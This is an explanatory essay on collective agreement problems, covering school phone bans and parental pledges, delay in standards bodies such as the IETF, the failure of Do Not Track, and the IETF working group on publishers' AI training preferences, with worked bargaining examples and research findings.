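A legislature could restrict phones in schools without the consent of every family. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had campaigned for years for phone-free schools, and lawmakers could count on large majorities for a ban during class. Opponents could be outvoted, and most of the students affected were too young to vote. If the rule had required consensus, the 43 percent of adults who oppose all-day bans would have been more than enough to block one.

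Many legislatures also avoided the hardest questions. Florida's 2023 law banned phones during instructional time and let districts add further restrictions. California required its districts to adopt a policy by July 2026 and let them choose between limiting phones and banning them. A class-only law is a *partial rule*, one that covers only the part of a problem on which all the groups agree. Costa Rica rejected a partial rule on cloning because it would have implied permission for the kinds of cloning it didn't cover. Supporters of phone-free schools had less reason to worry about implied permission, because few of them think texting at lunch is so wrong that a law should never appear to allow it, and a district could extend the ban later.

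Districts and schools were left to decide the details, so they also face the arguments about enforcement. The Youth Policy Lab's *First-of-its-kind national educator survey reveals both promise and peril* (2026) reports on a survey by Phones in Focus, a project of the researchers who ran the pouch study. More than 68,000 educators chose to take part. The share of their schools with all-day bans rose from 60 to 74 percent in a year, but only about half of the high schools had one. In Saavedra and colleagues' survey, half of the students under all-day bans still reported that phones were in use at lunch. Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff found in *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* that phone use had risen and enforcement had weakened by the end of the school year, and that teenagers noticed this more than adults did. Teachers in the Phones in Focus survey also estimated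 that a third of students use laptops in class for things like texting and social media, whatever the school's phone policy.

### Why one family cannot easily act alone

A parent who thinks phones harm children could decide not to buy one. But if classmates make plans in group chats, a child without a phone gets left out, and the parent has to weigh that against the phone's harm. Economists have measured a similar problem among college students who use social media.

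Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need, or would be willing to pay, in three situations. In the first, the student would leave the platform alone for four weeks. In the second, the student would leave after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at the same university to do so for pay. In the third, every participating student would leave together. The researchers said they would carry out the mass departure if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students. The average answers were:

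| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leave when the other participants have also been asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students wanted money to quit TikTok or Instagram alone but would, on average, pay for everyone to quit together. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for a joint exit. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. A general dislike of technology does not explain the results, because students in a similar experiment placed a high value on keeping map apps available to everyone.

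The students who took part may not be typical, because only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study. The researchers also did not study parents, younger children or phones themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues published the final version in the American Economic Review in December 2025.

If phones work in a similar way, an all-day school ban ensures that reluctant families' children aren't the only ones without a phone during the school day, something those families cannot ensure alone. A class-only ban helps much less, because children make plans and feel left out mostly at lunch and between lessons. Congress has considered bills that would change the platforms, but parents can also organize without legislation.

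One way is a *threshold pledge*, a promise that takes effect only once a stated number of others have made it. The best-known example for phones is Wait Until 8th, which parents in Austin, Texas, started in 2017. Parents promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, around age 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed. Children may still carry a basic phone for calls and texts, which eases much of the worry about emergencies.

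Some invented scores show what the threshold does. Suppose a family values giving the child a smartphone at −4, because of the harm it expects. Going without costs 7 if every classmate has one, and proportionally less if fewer do. With *s* as the share of classmates who have smartphones, the family prefers to wait when

7*s* < 4,

that is, when fewer than about 57 percent of classmates have one. If everyone else has one, waiting costs 7 and buying costs 4, so the family buys, even though it would be better off if nobody did. The pledge removes the risk of moving first. A family that signs gives up nothing until the tenth signature arrives, so parents can reveal what they want without leaving their child as the only one without a phone.

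Ten families may be too few, however. If ten families in a grade of 100 children wait, about 91 percent of each child's classmates will still have smartphones, far above the break-even point. On these numbers, about 44 families would have to wait. The pledge can work with ten if they are the families of the child's own friends, and parents who recruit through their children's friendships are likely to come close to that.

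Nobody enforces the pledge after it takes effect. This does not matter in the invented example, because each family prefers to wait once enough others do. In the experiment with college students, however, about 70 percent of users still wanted money to leave after the researchers had asked the other participants to go, so most of them would have been tempted to break such a promise. Parents may find it easier to keep the pledge, since they make the decision and are not attached to the apps as the child is, though they have to listen to the child ask for a phone.

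The campaign counted tens of thousands of families nationwide who signed in its first several years. More than 30 million American children are in kindergarten through eighth grade, so the signers were well under 1 percent of families with children that age. The count also includes families in grades where fewer than ten signed, and it does not measure how many parents kept the promise.

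## Why is consensus slow in standards bodies when every member wants a standard?

Companies that build internet equipment gain when everybody follows one rule, but they often disagree about which rule it should be. Many of them negotiate in *standards bodies*, voluntary organizations that write shared technical designs so that different firms' products work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a typical laptop uses 250 to 500 of these designs. Agreeing on one can take years, even when nearly every member prefers some standard to none. By contrast, a phone pledge can start with ten signatures because the parents who sign it all want the same thing from one another.

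### How a standards body decides

Standards bodies usually cannot force anyone to use what they publish. Firms adopt standards anyway because a device that cannot connect to other devices is hard to sell. A body's endorsement can therefore decide whose technology an industry builds on, so members have reason to fight over it.

ANSI's looser definition of consensus, quoted in Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2008), requires "substantial agreement" among "directly and materially affected interests". The International Organization for Standardization requires that there be no "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned.

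The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols, works by "rough consensus," a term it has not formally defined. Participants often describe it as the dominant view of a working group, supported by well over 51 percent of active members, and the group's chair judges whether it exists. *HTTP Cookies*, a history of the web cookie standard, explains that the group must hear every view but doesn't have to accept them all. Even so, according to a 2004 IETF document, one vocal person could hold up a group, and the organization had no good way to handle this without also silencing people who had real objections.

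The members of a standards body have several reasons to prefer their own designs, which creates a distributional conflict over which design becomes the standard. A firm with many existing customers wants a standard that spares it from replacing their equipment. A firm that is ready to ship a product wants the standard to match it, and its rivals have reason to stall until they catch up. Other firms hold patents they hope to license. In one IETF group, Microsoft and AOL submitted competing proposals for instant messaging while they were fighting each other in the market.

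### A war of attrition in numbers

When neither side can compensate the other for giving way, the talks become a war of attrition, the waiting contest in Fearon's model. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, first applied this idea to standards committees. They concluded that a committee reaches a common standard more often than a market race does, but more slowly.

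The expected wait for agreement can be calculated for two firms with rival designs, using illustrative numbers. The firm whose design becomes the standard gets 10, the firm that gives way gets 4, and both get nothing until one gives way. Both discount the future at 10 percent a year.

1. Holding out has a price. A firm that could have had 4 today loses 10 percent of it, or 0.4, for each year it waits.
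2. Holding out may also pay. If the rival gives way first, the firm gets 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6. If the rival gives way at a rate of *h* a year, waiting brings in 6*h* a year on average.
3. The two amounts have to be equal. If waiting paid more than it cost, a firm would never give way, and if it paid less, the firm would give way at once.

Writing *W* for the winner's payoff, *L* for the loser's and *r* for the discount rate, the balance is *rL* = *h*(*W* − *L*), so

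*h* = *rL* / (*W* − *L*) = 0.1 × 4 / (10 − 4) = 0.067.

Either firm may give way, so the standoff ends at twice this rate, 0.133 a year, and lasts 1 / 0.133 = 7.5 years on average. The table shows what happens if the winner shares some of its gain.

| Case | Winner gets | Loser gets | Rate at which each side gives way | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No concession | 10 | 4 | 0.067 a year | 7.5 years |
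| Winner hands over 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.3 a year | 1.7 years |
| Winner gives up 2, but only 1 reaches the loser | 8 | 5 | 0.167 a year | 3 years |

A concession of 2 shortens the wait so much because a member then loses 0.6 instead of 0.4 for each year it holds out, and gains 2 instead of 6 if it wins.

Without a concession, the firms waste most of the value the standard could add for them. On the first day, each is indifferent between giving way and holding out, so the contest is worth only 4 to each. Tossing a coin that day would be worth an average of 7 to each. Another possible outcome is that one firm gives way immediately because everybody expects it to. Other firms may once have deferred to IBM and AT&T in this way.

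Firms rarely settle these disputes with cash. Customers seldom sit on the committee, so an agreement among competitors to pay one another for votes could break antitrust law. Payments would also encourage firms to submit weak designs in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. Firms therefore usually offer technical compromises or cheap patent licenses, and the giver may lose more than the receiver gains.

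### What commercial interests did to the IETF

The economist Timothy Simcoe built a model in which designs can improve while the committee argues. Each member sponsors one design. In every round, members pay a cost to take part and may improve their own designs. The member with the best design then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may include concessions. If any member refuses, the committee goes to another round.

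A losing member accepts a design of quality *x* when

π(*x*) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*.

Here π(*x*) is the design's value to a member whose own proposal lost. The winner gives up *b* per member in the concession, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *b* that benefits the recipient. The right side is the value of another round, *V*, discounted by β for the delay. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model made the same kind of comparison, but their fallback was a budget rather than more bargaining.

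Some delay in this model is useful because the designs get better. The committee searches for too long only when members care whose design wins and concessions are worth less than cash (γ < 1). Otherwise, it stops at the point that is best for the group. The model assumes unanimity, which is stricter than ANSI's definition of consensus, so it probably overstates the power of a lone objector.

Simcoe tested it on the IETF between 1993 and 2003. The IETF began in 1986 with 21 government-funded researchers. By 1993 about half its participants came from the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80 percent did. For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organizations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses (.com or .net).

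Groups with more companies might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. As a control group, Simcoe used the informational and experimental papers that the IETF publishes through the same process as its standards, often from the same groups, but does not endorse. Firms have little reason to fight over these papers because no firm has to redesign a product because of one. If commercial participation slows the standards but not these papers, conflict over which firms benefit is a likely cause. The study of phone pouches used the same difference-in-differences method.

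As the commercial share of a group rose from 60 to 100 percent, its standards took steadily longer, while the other papers took about as long as before. In the 2008 draft Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 5 to 8 days to a standard, or about seven months over the decade. Simcoe (2010), in a later draft of *Standard Setting Committees*, reported these estimates:

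| Method | Extra days per percentage point |
| --- | --- |
| Standards compared with other papers | 7.8 |
| Same, with only closely matched documents | 6.8 |
| Same matched documents, compared within one working group | 5.4 |
| Corrected for authors who change track | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without the control group | 4.2 |

The fourth method accounts for authors who switch to an experimental paper when they meet fierce resistance, which would hide conflict from the comparison. Simcoe used words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft as a sign of the author's original intent. The resulting estimate is higher but imprecise. At 7.8 days a point, a rise of 30 points adds almost eight months. The abstract of the published article, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), gives no per-point figure but keeps the conclusion that distributional conflict helps explain the slowdown.

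The eight-month delay from commercial rivalry is a little under half of the IETF's slowdown. Standards first submitted in 1993 took 490 days on average, and those first submitted in 2001 took 1,002. The control papers also slowed, from 221 days to 692. Simcoe assumes that conflict does not affect these papers, so it cannot explain their slowdown. The IETF was getting slower overall, and commercial rivalry slowed its standards further.

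Two other results fit the bargaining explanation. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, perhaps because these authors work on only one or two standards and cannot trade a favor in one committee for a favor in another. Delay grew most in applications and data transport, where companies were inventing products, whereas engineers had settled the lower layers of the network before most companies arrived.

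The IETF has slowed further since then. Perkins (2024) put the median time to publication at 469 days in 2001 and 1,170 in 2022. Perkins' figure for 2001 is lower than Simcoe's partly because it is a median, and it counts documents differently. According to Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, the average document approved that year took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group.

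The growing share of private-sector participants cannot explain much of the slowdown. That share was already over 80 percent in 2001, so even a rise to 100 percent would add only about five months at the rate Simcoe estimated, while the median time rose by almost two years. Simcoe also found that the effect of each percentage point grew over time, so rivalry may account for more than five months. But McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that protocols had also become more complex, and Perkins suggested that a maturing system may take longer to extend.

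### What a neutral tie-breaker can do

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2012) describes one clear benefit of delay. Suppose each sponsor knows the quality of its own design but not its rival's, and everybody earns more from a better standard. A sponsor with a poor design gains less by winning, so it gives way sooner and the better design wins.

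Waiting for one sponsor to give way can reveal the better design, but it causes long delays when the winner gets much more than the loser. The delay is most wasteful when both designs are good, because the sponsors are holding out over a small difference. Farrell and Simcoe asked whether a neutral party could help without knowing the quality of either design. In their model, this party can only let the contest run for a while and then, if nobody has given way, toss a coin.

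Suppose the quality of each design is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and payoffs rise in proportion to the quality of the winning design. The next table uses their formulas to show the average quality of the standard, discounted at a rate of 10 percent for the time it took to agree.

| Procedure | Winner and loser split 10 to 4 | Winner and loser split 8 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin on the first day | 5.0 | 5.0 |
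| Wait until one side gives way | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Neutral party steps in at the best moment | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Adopt the better design at once (impossible without knowing which it is) | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In the first column, the best time for the neutral party to step in is after a little under a year, when sponsors with designs below 2.5 have given way and the two remaining designs average 6.25. Waiting until the end is slightly worse than the coin toss, and the neutral party does better than both. In the second column, where the winner has shared some of its gain, waiting works well by itself and the neutral party adds very little.

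Sponsors whose designs rate below 2.5 don't hold on for the coin toss, because they would get more by losing. A sponsor whose design rates exactly 2.5 would get the same either way, 10 × 2.5 = 25 by winning and 4 × 6.25 = 25 by losing to a rival who is still in the contest, whose design rates 6.25 on average.

The neutral party could be a government agency with a deadline, a large customer, or a member that has no design of its own and holds the deciding vote. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe 2013) recounts how American regulators played a similar role when they chose a digital television standard after years of delay. Farrell and Simcoe were wary of an official coin toss because it could encourage weak proposals and leave the losers unwilling to adopt the result. Delay also does less to sort strong proposals from weak ones if some firms hold out simply because they can wait longer. Large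 firms are often able to wait, while small firms tend to need a standard sooner.

*Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (Hardie, 2004) proposed experimental procedures for the few IETF groups that agree that they must make a decision but cannot agree on what it should be.

Standards bodies have other ways to reach consensus faster. They can start before firms have committed to rival designs, although few companies will pay to develop something that has no market yet. They can also require free patent licenses, so that firms have less at stake in whose design is chosen. That might drive away firms that take part only to promote their own technology, and those firms do much of the work. Of the 245 firms that built products with one version of the Ethernet networking standard, only 71 sent anyone to committee meetings. But participation did not collapse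 when the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, and VITA, another standards body, tightened their patent rules.

Committees can also standardize only the parts everyone agrees on and let each firm do the rest its own way. A partial standard is easier to accept than a partial ban on cloning was, because engineers rarely take a gap in a technical document as moral approval of what it leaves out.

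### Disputes over values

The war of attrition model assumes that losing is still better than having no standard. In the example, the loser gets 4 and the average wait is 7.5 years. If the loser got 1, the wait would be 45 years, and if it got nothing, neither side would ever give way. In the invented scores for the cloning talks, the bloc that wanted a total ban rated a narrow ban at −2. That bloc lost nothing it wanted by waiting, and a neutral party's coin toss could not have made it sign. The model therefore fits a dispute over values only when each side would rather have the other's rule than no rule.

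Concessions are also harder to find when the disagreement is moral. A firm that loses a standards contest may be content with a free patent license, but a government that believes research cloning kills human beings would probably be insulted by an offer of payment. Farrell and Simcoe cite the economist Alvin Roth's work on bargains that people refuse to settle with money because they find it repugnant. The extra delay for academic and non-profit authors is weak evidence that people with non-commercial aims are harder to satisfy, because these authors were mostly university engineers and technical associations, and Simcoe had no sign that they held out on moral grounds.

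In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a sponsor holds out longer when its design is better for everyone, so delay helps select good proposals. This main justification for delay does not apply to disputes over values. People who hold out over embryos or privacy do so because they feel strongly or lose little by waiting, and neither makes them right.

Simcoe thought the analysis could extend to codes of conduct and certification programs, but acknowledged that compliance might be the bigger problem there. A technical standard needs little enforcement because a firm that ignores it ends up with a product that does not connect, whereas someone who ignores a ban may gain from doing so.

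Some disputes involve both money and values, as in the talks over Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user, and in the IETF's AI Preferences group. A concession that satisfies an advertising company may not satisfy a member who thinks tracking is wrong.

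## What stopped agreement on signals against web tracking and AI training?

Between 2011 and 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) worked on a signal that would let people refuse online tracking. Since January 2025 a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has worked on a similar signal that would let publishers refuse some uses of their pages by AI companies. Hardly anyone in either group opposed having a signal, but the W3C group could not agree on what "tracking" covered, and the IETF group could not agree on what "training", "search" and "AI use" covered.

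Negotiators of a treaty or statute can compromise on exceptions, deadlines and inspections. A yes-or-no signal gives them almost none of these options, so they bargain over coverage and strictness mostly by negotiating a definition.

### A browser setting called Do Not Track

When a browser opens a page, it sends requests to the site and to outside companies whose material appears there, such as advertising networks. A network that has put an identifying cookie in the browser can recognize that browser on every site that carries the network's ads, and record what one person reads. Do Not Track added a line to each request, "DNT: 1", meaning that the user did not want to be tracked. The ad loaded whether or not the network complied, so a firm lost nothing by ignoring the signal, whereas it would lose something by ignoring an ordinary technical standard.

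The W3C had tried something similar in 2002, when it adopted P3P, a format that let browsers compare a site's stated uses of data with the user's preferences. Microsoft built P3P into its browsers, but it failed because companies ignored or gamed it and few users adopted it, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recalled in 2013.

The W3C's tracking group first met in September 2011 and grew to 110 members, according to the law blog Inside Privacy (2013). Advertisers offered to stop showing targeted ads to people who turned the signal on, but wanted to keep collecting their data. Privacy advocates replied that people turn it on because they don't want their data collected, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tim Berners-Lee To Decide Fate Of W3C Privacy Group*. Under the advertisers' proposal, users would see fewer ads for shoes they had already viewed elsewhere, but would have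 no way to tell that the data collection continued.

Both sides accepted that some data collection would continue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, conceded that companies might keep small amounts of data for security or audits. But at a 2012 meeting in Amsterdam, a vice president of the Direct Marketing Association proposed an exception for marketing, which she called "as American as apple pie". Roy Fielding, another member, answered that collecting data for targeted marketing was exactly what the user was trying to turn off.

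That year Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Privacy groups saw this as a sensible protection, but advertisers thought the signal no longer showed what the user had chosen. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's umbrella body, said its members need not honor a signal that a browser maker had set. Fielding changed Apache, the widely used web server software, to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10.

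The default also affected how much a deal would cost. Suppose a network has 100 million users and earns an extra $2 a year from each one it can track. If 5 percent of them find the setting and turn it on, honoring it costs $10 million a year. If browsers turn it on for everybody and 95 percent leave it on, the cost is $190 million. A company could accept the first cost to stay on good terms with regulators but refuse the second, even if the definition of tracking were the same.

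### The breakdown of 2013

In June 2013 the group's leaders presented a draft standard. The Digital Advertising Alliance wrote a counterproposal, and the two chairs, Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter, rejected it. The July deadline passed without a decision. The Alliance walked out on September 17, two years after the first meeting, when the group still had no definition of tracking.

Swire, who had left the group earlier that month, wrote to its members: "I no longer see any workable path to a standard". He meant one that both the Alliance and the advocates of stricter rules would actively support, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. Three trade bodies that belonged to the Alliance stayed in the talks. One of them, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, expected no agreement but explained that if only two stakeholders remained, those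 two would write the standard.

In October the W3C polled the group on whether to continue. Of the 43 people who answered, 22 wanted to continue and 20 said that working in the group was not in their interests, including 17 who preferred to stop altogether. The leaders' latest plan for proceeding drew 26 votes against, so even some members who wanted to continue opposed it.

The comments that members filed with their votes don't show the partisan split described in The Register's *How the W3C met its Waterloo at the Do Not Track vote*, with the advertising side against the work and privacy advocates among those for it. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, called the proceeding "a farce", and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog wrote that there was nothing dishonorable in admitting that the differences were too great. The Alliance voted to disband as well. It had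 already left and lost nothing by voting this way, but the privacy advocates were giving up on a project they had spent two years on.

The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about one user's activity across several distinct contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. This was close to how the privacy groups understood tracking, and the group could agree on it partly because the strongest objectors had left. By 2016 the group had published nearly final versions of both the signal and the rules for obeying it, but few companies adopted them. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or the wider industry. Apple removed the setting from its browser soon afterwards because trackers could use the signal to help identify people.

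### Did either side need a deal?

Without a standard, advertisers could keep tracking people and run an opt-out program on their own terms. That was close to what they wanted, and only an outside threat could have made it worse for them.

Privacy groups had more reason to want a rule, but they did not want a weak one. In 2012 the EFF ranked a fair standard that companies adopted as the best likely result, followed by a fair standard that few adopted. It ranked a weak standard that companies adopted below both, because it thought this would legitimize intrusive tracking and mislead the public. Costa Rica had objected to a narrow cloning treaty in much the same way. If the EFF's ranking was typical, privacy groups would have refused the weak text even when the only alternative was a standard that companies ignored. Do Not Track would then differ from the waiting contests between firms with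 rival designs, where the loser still gains from having a standard.

Advertisers had little reason to expect legislation. The Obama administration had based its privacy policy on voluntary codes, and the Federal Trade Commission backed a standard written by industry that would not require a law. Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced Do Not Track bills in 2011 and 2013, but neither reached a vote on the Senate floor. When the talks failed, Simpson called for a law, but his side had no way to get one passed.

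Justin Brookman, who had become a co-chair after Swire left, warned that ending the talks would lead to an escalation by regulators, browser makers and others. Apple and Mozilla did build increasingly strict tracking limits into their own products, which they could do without anyone else's consent. A regulator with real power came later, at the state level.

### Global Privacy Control

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to the state's voters. The threat was credible because the vote would have gone ahead without any industry group's agreement. Within days, the legislature passed its own version so that Mactaggart would withdraw the measure. That law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets people tell a business not to sell their personal information. Regulations that took effect in August 2020 required businesses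 to accept a browser signal as a valid request.

A coalition of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers announced Global Privacy Control in October 2020. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, adding one line to each request, but businesses covered by California's privacy law must obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims that it had sold customers' data and ignored the signal. Another California law, signed in 2025, requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

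Global Privacy Control borrowed the terms "sell" and "share" from the statute, so it did not need its own definition of tracking. Companies still argued over those words. Many held that letting an advertising network collect data on their sites was not a sale, since no money changed hands. California voters settled much of this in 2020 by approving a measure that also covered sharing data for advertising across different sites. The result falls between the two readings of Do Not Track. A business that receives the signal may still collect data on its own site, but it may not pass the data on to advertisers for use across sites. This compromise did not require either camp's agreement because a majority of California voters approved it, and it binds only companies that do business in the state.

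### Publishers, search engines and AI companies

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, which pages they may fetch. The file cannot state what a crawler may do with a page afterwards. A site can block one company's training crawler by name, but it must find out how each company behaves and keep watching for new ones, according to a workshop report that the RFC Editor published for the internet standards community.

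The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to write a shared vocabulary for publishers' preferences and a way of attaching those preferences to pages. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists technical enforcement and auditing of AI training as out of scope.

Publishers and AI companies disagree about three uses of a page.

- *Training* means using the page to build or improve an AI model. Many publishers want to refuse this, and several large AI companies are willing to let them.
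- *Search* means listing the page in results that link to it. Nearly all publishers want this. EDRLab, a European digital publishing organization, expected most if not all of them to say yes, but called rewritten snippets and pure answer engines "deal breakers".
- *Use in answers* means fetching the page when somebody asks a question and writing a reply from it. Publishers fear that readers will take the reply and never visit the site.

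Publishers fared poorly without an agreed rule. Until 2026, a site could keep a page out of Google's AI features only by also keeping it out of Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Publishers that depend on Google for readers could hardly use that option.

AI companies had less need for a standard, though more than advertisers had in 2013. Publishers were suing them. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points out that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most of the largest American and European model companies had committed to respect machine-readable preferences. These commitments made a clear signal useful to the companies, but they also made a broad definition riskier, since the companies might have to obey it in Europe.

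### What counts as training, search or use

At a meeting in London in the summer of 2025, the group could not resolve a disagreement over a broad category for using pages in AI systems after training. The editors kept the category in the draft. Open Future (2025), a European policy organization that includes one of the editors, Paul Keller, still thought the group was close to consensus. In September the chairs issued a last call, the final request for objections before a group sends its document on for approval.

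Several participants objected that AI is a technique, so a preference about whether anyone may use AI on a page is a little like a preference about whether anyone may process it with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a publisher who refused "AI" might be refusing to appear in search at all. The group started again with categories based on purpose, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explained, and the IETF moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026.

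The definitions have kept changing since then. The table draws on that October proposal, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025), the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) and the version that Keller and Thomson (2026) published in August.

| Date | Training | Search | Use in AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, proposal | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | AI output that links to its source and uses only verbatim excerpts | Any output an AI system presents to its users |
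| December 2025, draft | The same | Links with verbatim excerpts | Removed |
| April 2026, meeting | Producing or refining any AI model | Links with excerpts, no longer strictly verbatim | Under discussion again, as "AI input" |
| August 2026, draft | Changing the learned parameters of a model that is used to generate synthetic content | Directing users to the page, with no summaries | Absent |

Even "training", the least disputed of the three, was hard to define. Some members feared that if the definition covered only models built to generate text or images, a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. A broad definition would also cover spam filters and tools that detect child abuse images, which few publishers want to obstruct. In a poll at the April meeting, participants strongly favored the broad version. The August draft is narrower again,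 but it depends on how people use the model rather than what its makers designed it for. This only partly addresses the members' fear, because the company will already have trained the model on a publisher's page before anyone puts it to a new use.

The dispute over search was about fine points of wording. In April, three-quarters of those polled wanted to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim, so that search engines could offer translation or text-to-speech. The August draft allows changes of this kind but excludes summaries. It also lets a search engine train models on a page that permits search, if it uses those models only for that search service.

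The use of web content in AI answers divided people most. Publishers at the April meeting cited figures showing that crawling for AI answers was replacing ordinary search traffic, and complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that AI systems had stitched together from several sites. An opponent replied that trying to control what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. In June the EFF, an ally of the privacy groups over Do Not Track, attacked the IETF's work in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*. In it, Noble (2026) argued that automated access to public information is a central value of the internet and powers tools for finding and preserving that information. On this issue, civil liberties advocates distrusted the signal itself, or at least a broad one.

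### Cutting the text to what is undisputed

By March 2026 the chairs had taken many of the contentious terms out of the draft and were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The August deadline still passed without a finished standard. The draft of August 19 covers only training and search, and carries a notice in capital letters that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

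The next draft, in September, again covered AI answers, alongside training and search, according to *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026) on the Japanese site AI観測ラボ. By early November the group had nearly settled "training" and provisionally agreed on most of "search", but the talks on AI use remained contentious, Cooper reported. The group had sessions at the IETF meeting in San Francisco from November 14 to 20. A chair had already polled members about another meeting in February 2027, so it seems nobody expected to finish in San Francisco.

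Some companies did not wait for the working group. On October 30, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a short proposal to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, for one robots.txt entry that asks every participating company not to train on a site. The proposal borrows the working group's definition of training. It has no formal standing in the IETF's process, but that will hardly matter if enough sites use the entry. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced that they would support it, by 2027 according to Cooper. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary.

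The case for cutting the text is strong when it comes to training. Publishers can refuse training and still appear in search, and a single entry replaces a list of crawlers that they would otherwise have to keep updating. The EFF's 2012 complaint that a weak standard would do almost nothing and still look respectable doesn't apply to a training opt-out that companies honor.

The draft also handles implied permission better than the cloning treaties did. If a publisher refuses training and mentions nothing else, software must record the publisher's view on other uses as "unknown", not "allowed". But the draft does not specify what a company should do when the answer is unknown, and a company that wants to use the page will probably go ahead.

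The omission hurts publishers more. They expect to lose readers to AI answers, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention has shifted from training to this kind of use. Publishers may also lose bargaining power. AI companies want a clear training signal, partly because of the European code, and publishers who have helped write one have less left to trade for a rule on answers. States that wanted a total ban on cloning had the same fear about a first treaty on cloned babies. So far the fear looks somewhat exaggerated here, since the topic keeps returning to the draft, and the August version dropped a clause that would have barred any later category broad enough to include training or search.

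Outside pressure may do more for publishers than the working group can. In 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features. Google said it would offer the control worldwide, according to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, but publishers doubted it would protect them much because many searches already end without a click.

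The draft also lost text that helped libraries and archives. The December version gave examples of good reasons to ignore a preference, such as making captions for disabled people or preserving old websites. Some members wanted to keep the examples because cautious institutions might otherwise assume they had to obey every signal. Others thought listing exceptions went beyond the group's remit. By August the examples were gone, and the draft stated only that recipients of a preference can choose whether to follow it.

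The four companies' entry has not ended the argument over definitions either. OpenAI says the signal covers the training of generative foundation models. When a site uses the signal, Google will also stop using its pages to support Gemini's answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). The same line therefore restricts Google more than OpenAI, and a publisher can't use it to keep pages out of Gemini's training data while still letting them support its answers.

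## Why have both houses of Congress backed child online safety bills without passing a law?

California made companies obey a privacy signal by passing a law they could not veto. Congress has the same power over social media, and large majorities in both chambers have voted to use it to protect children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) 91 to 3 in July 2024. The House passed a package containing its own version 267 to 117 in June 2026, and a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version again in August. Congress still hasn't passed a law because both chambers must pass the same text, and they disagree about one clause, the duty of care.

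### From one bill to two

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in 2022. In a 2024 speech, *Blackburn Discusses Advancement of Kids Online Safety Act on Senate Floor*, Blackburn said they acted on reports that Meta's leaders knew Instagram was harming teenage girls. Axios (2023) reported that a Senate committee approved the bill in July 2023, although several members wanted changes to address fears that it would harm LGBTQ communities online.

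The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3, but the House never took it up. Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides what reaches the House floor, reportedly called it "overbroad", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start again in 2025.

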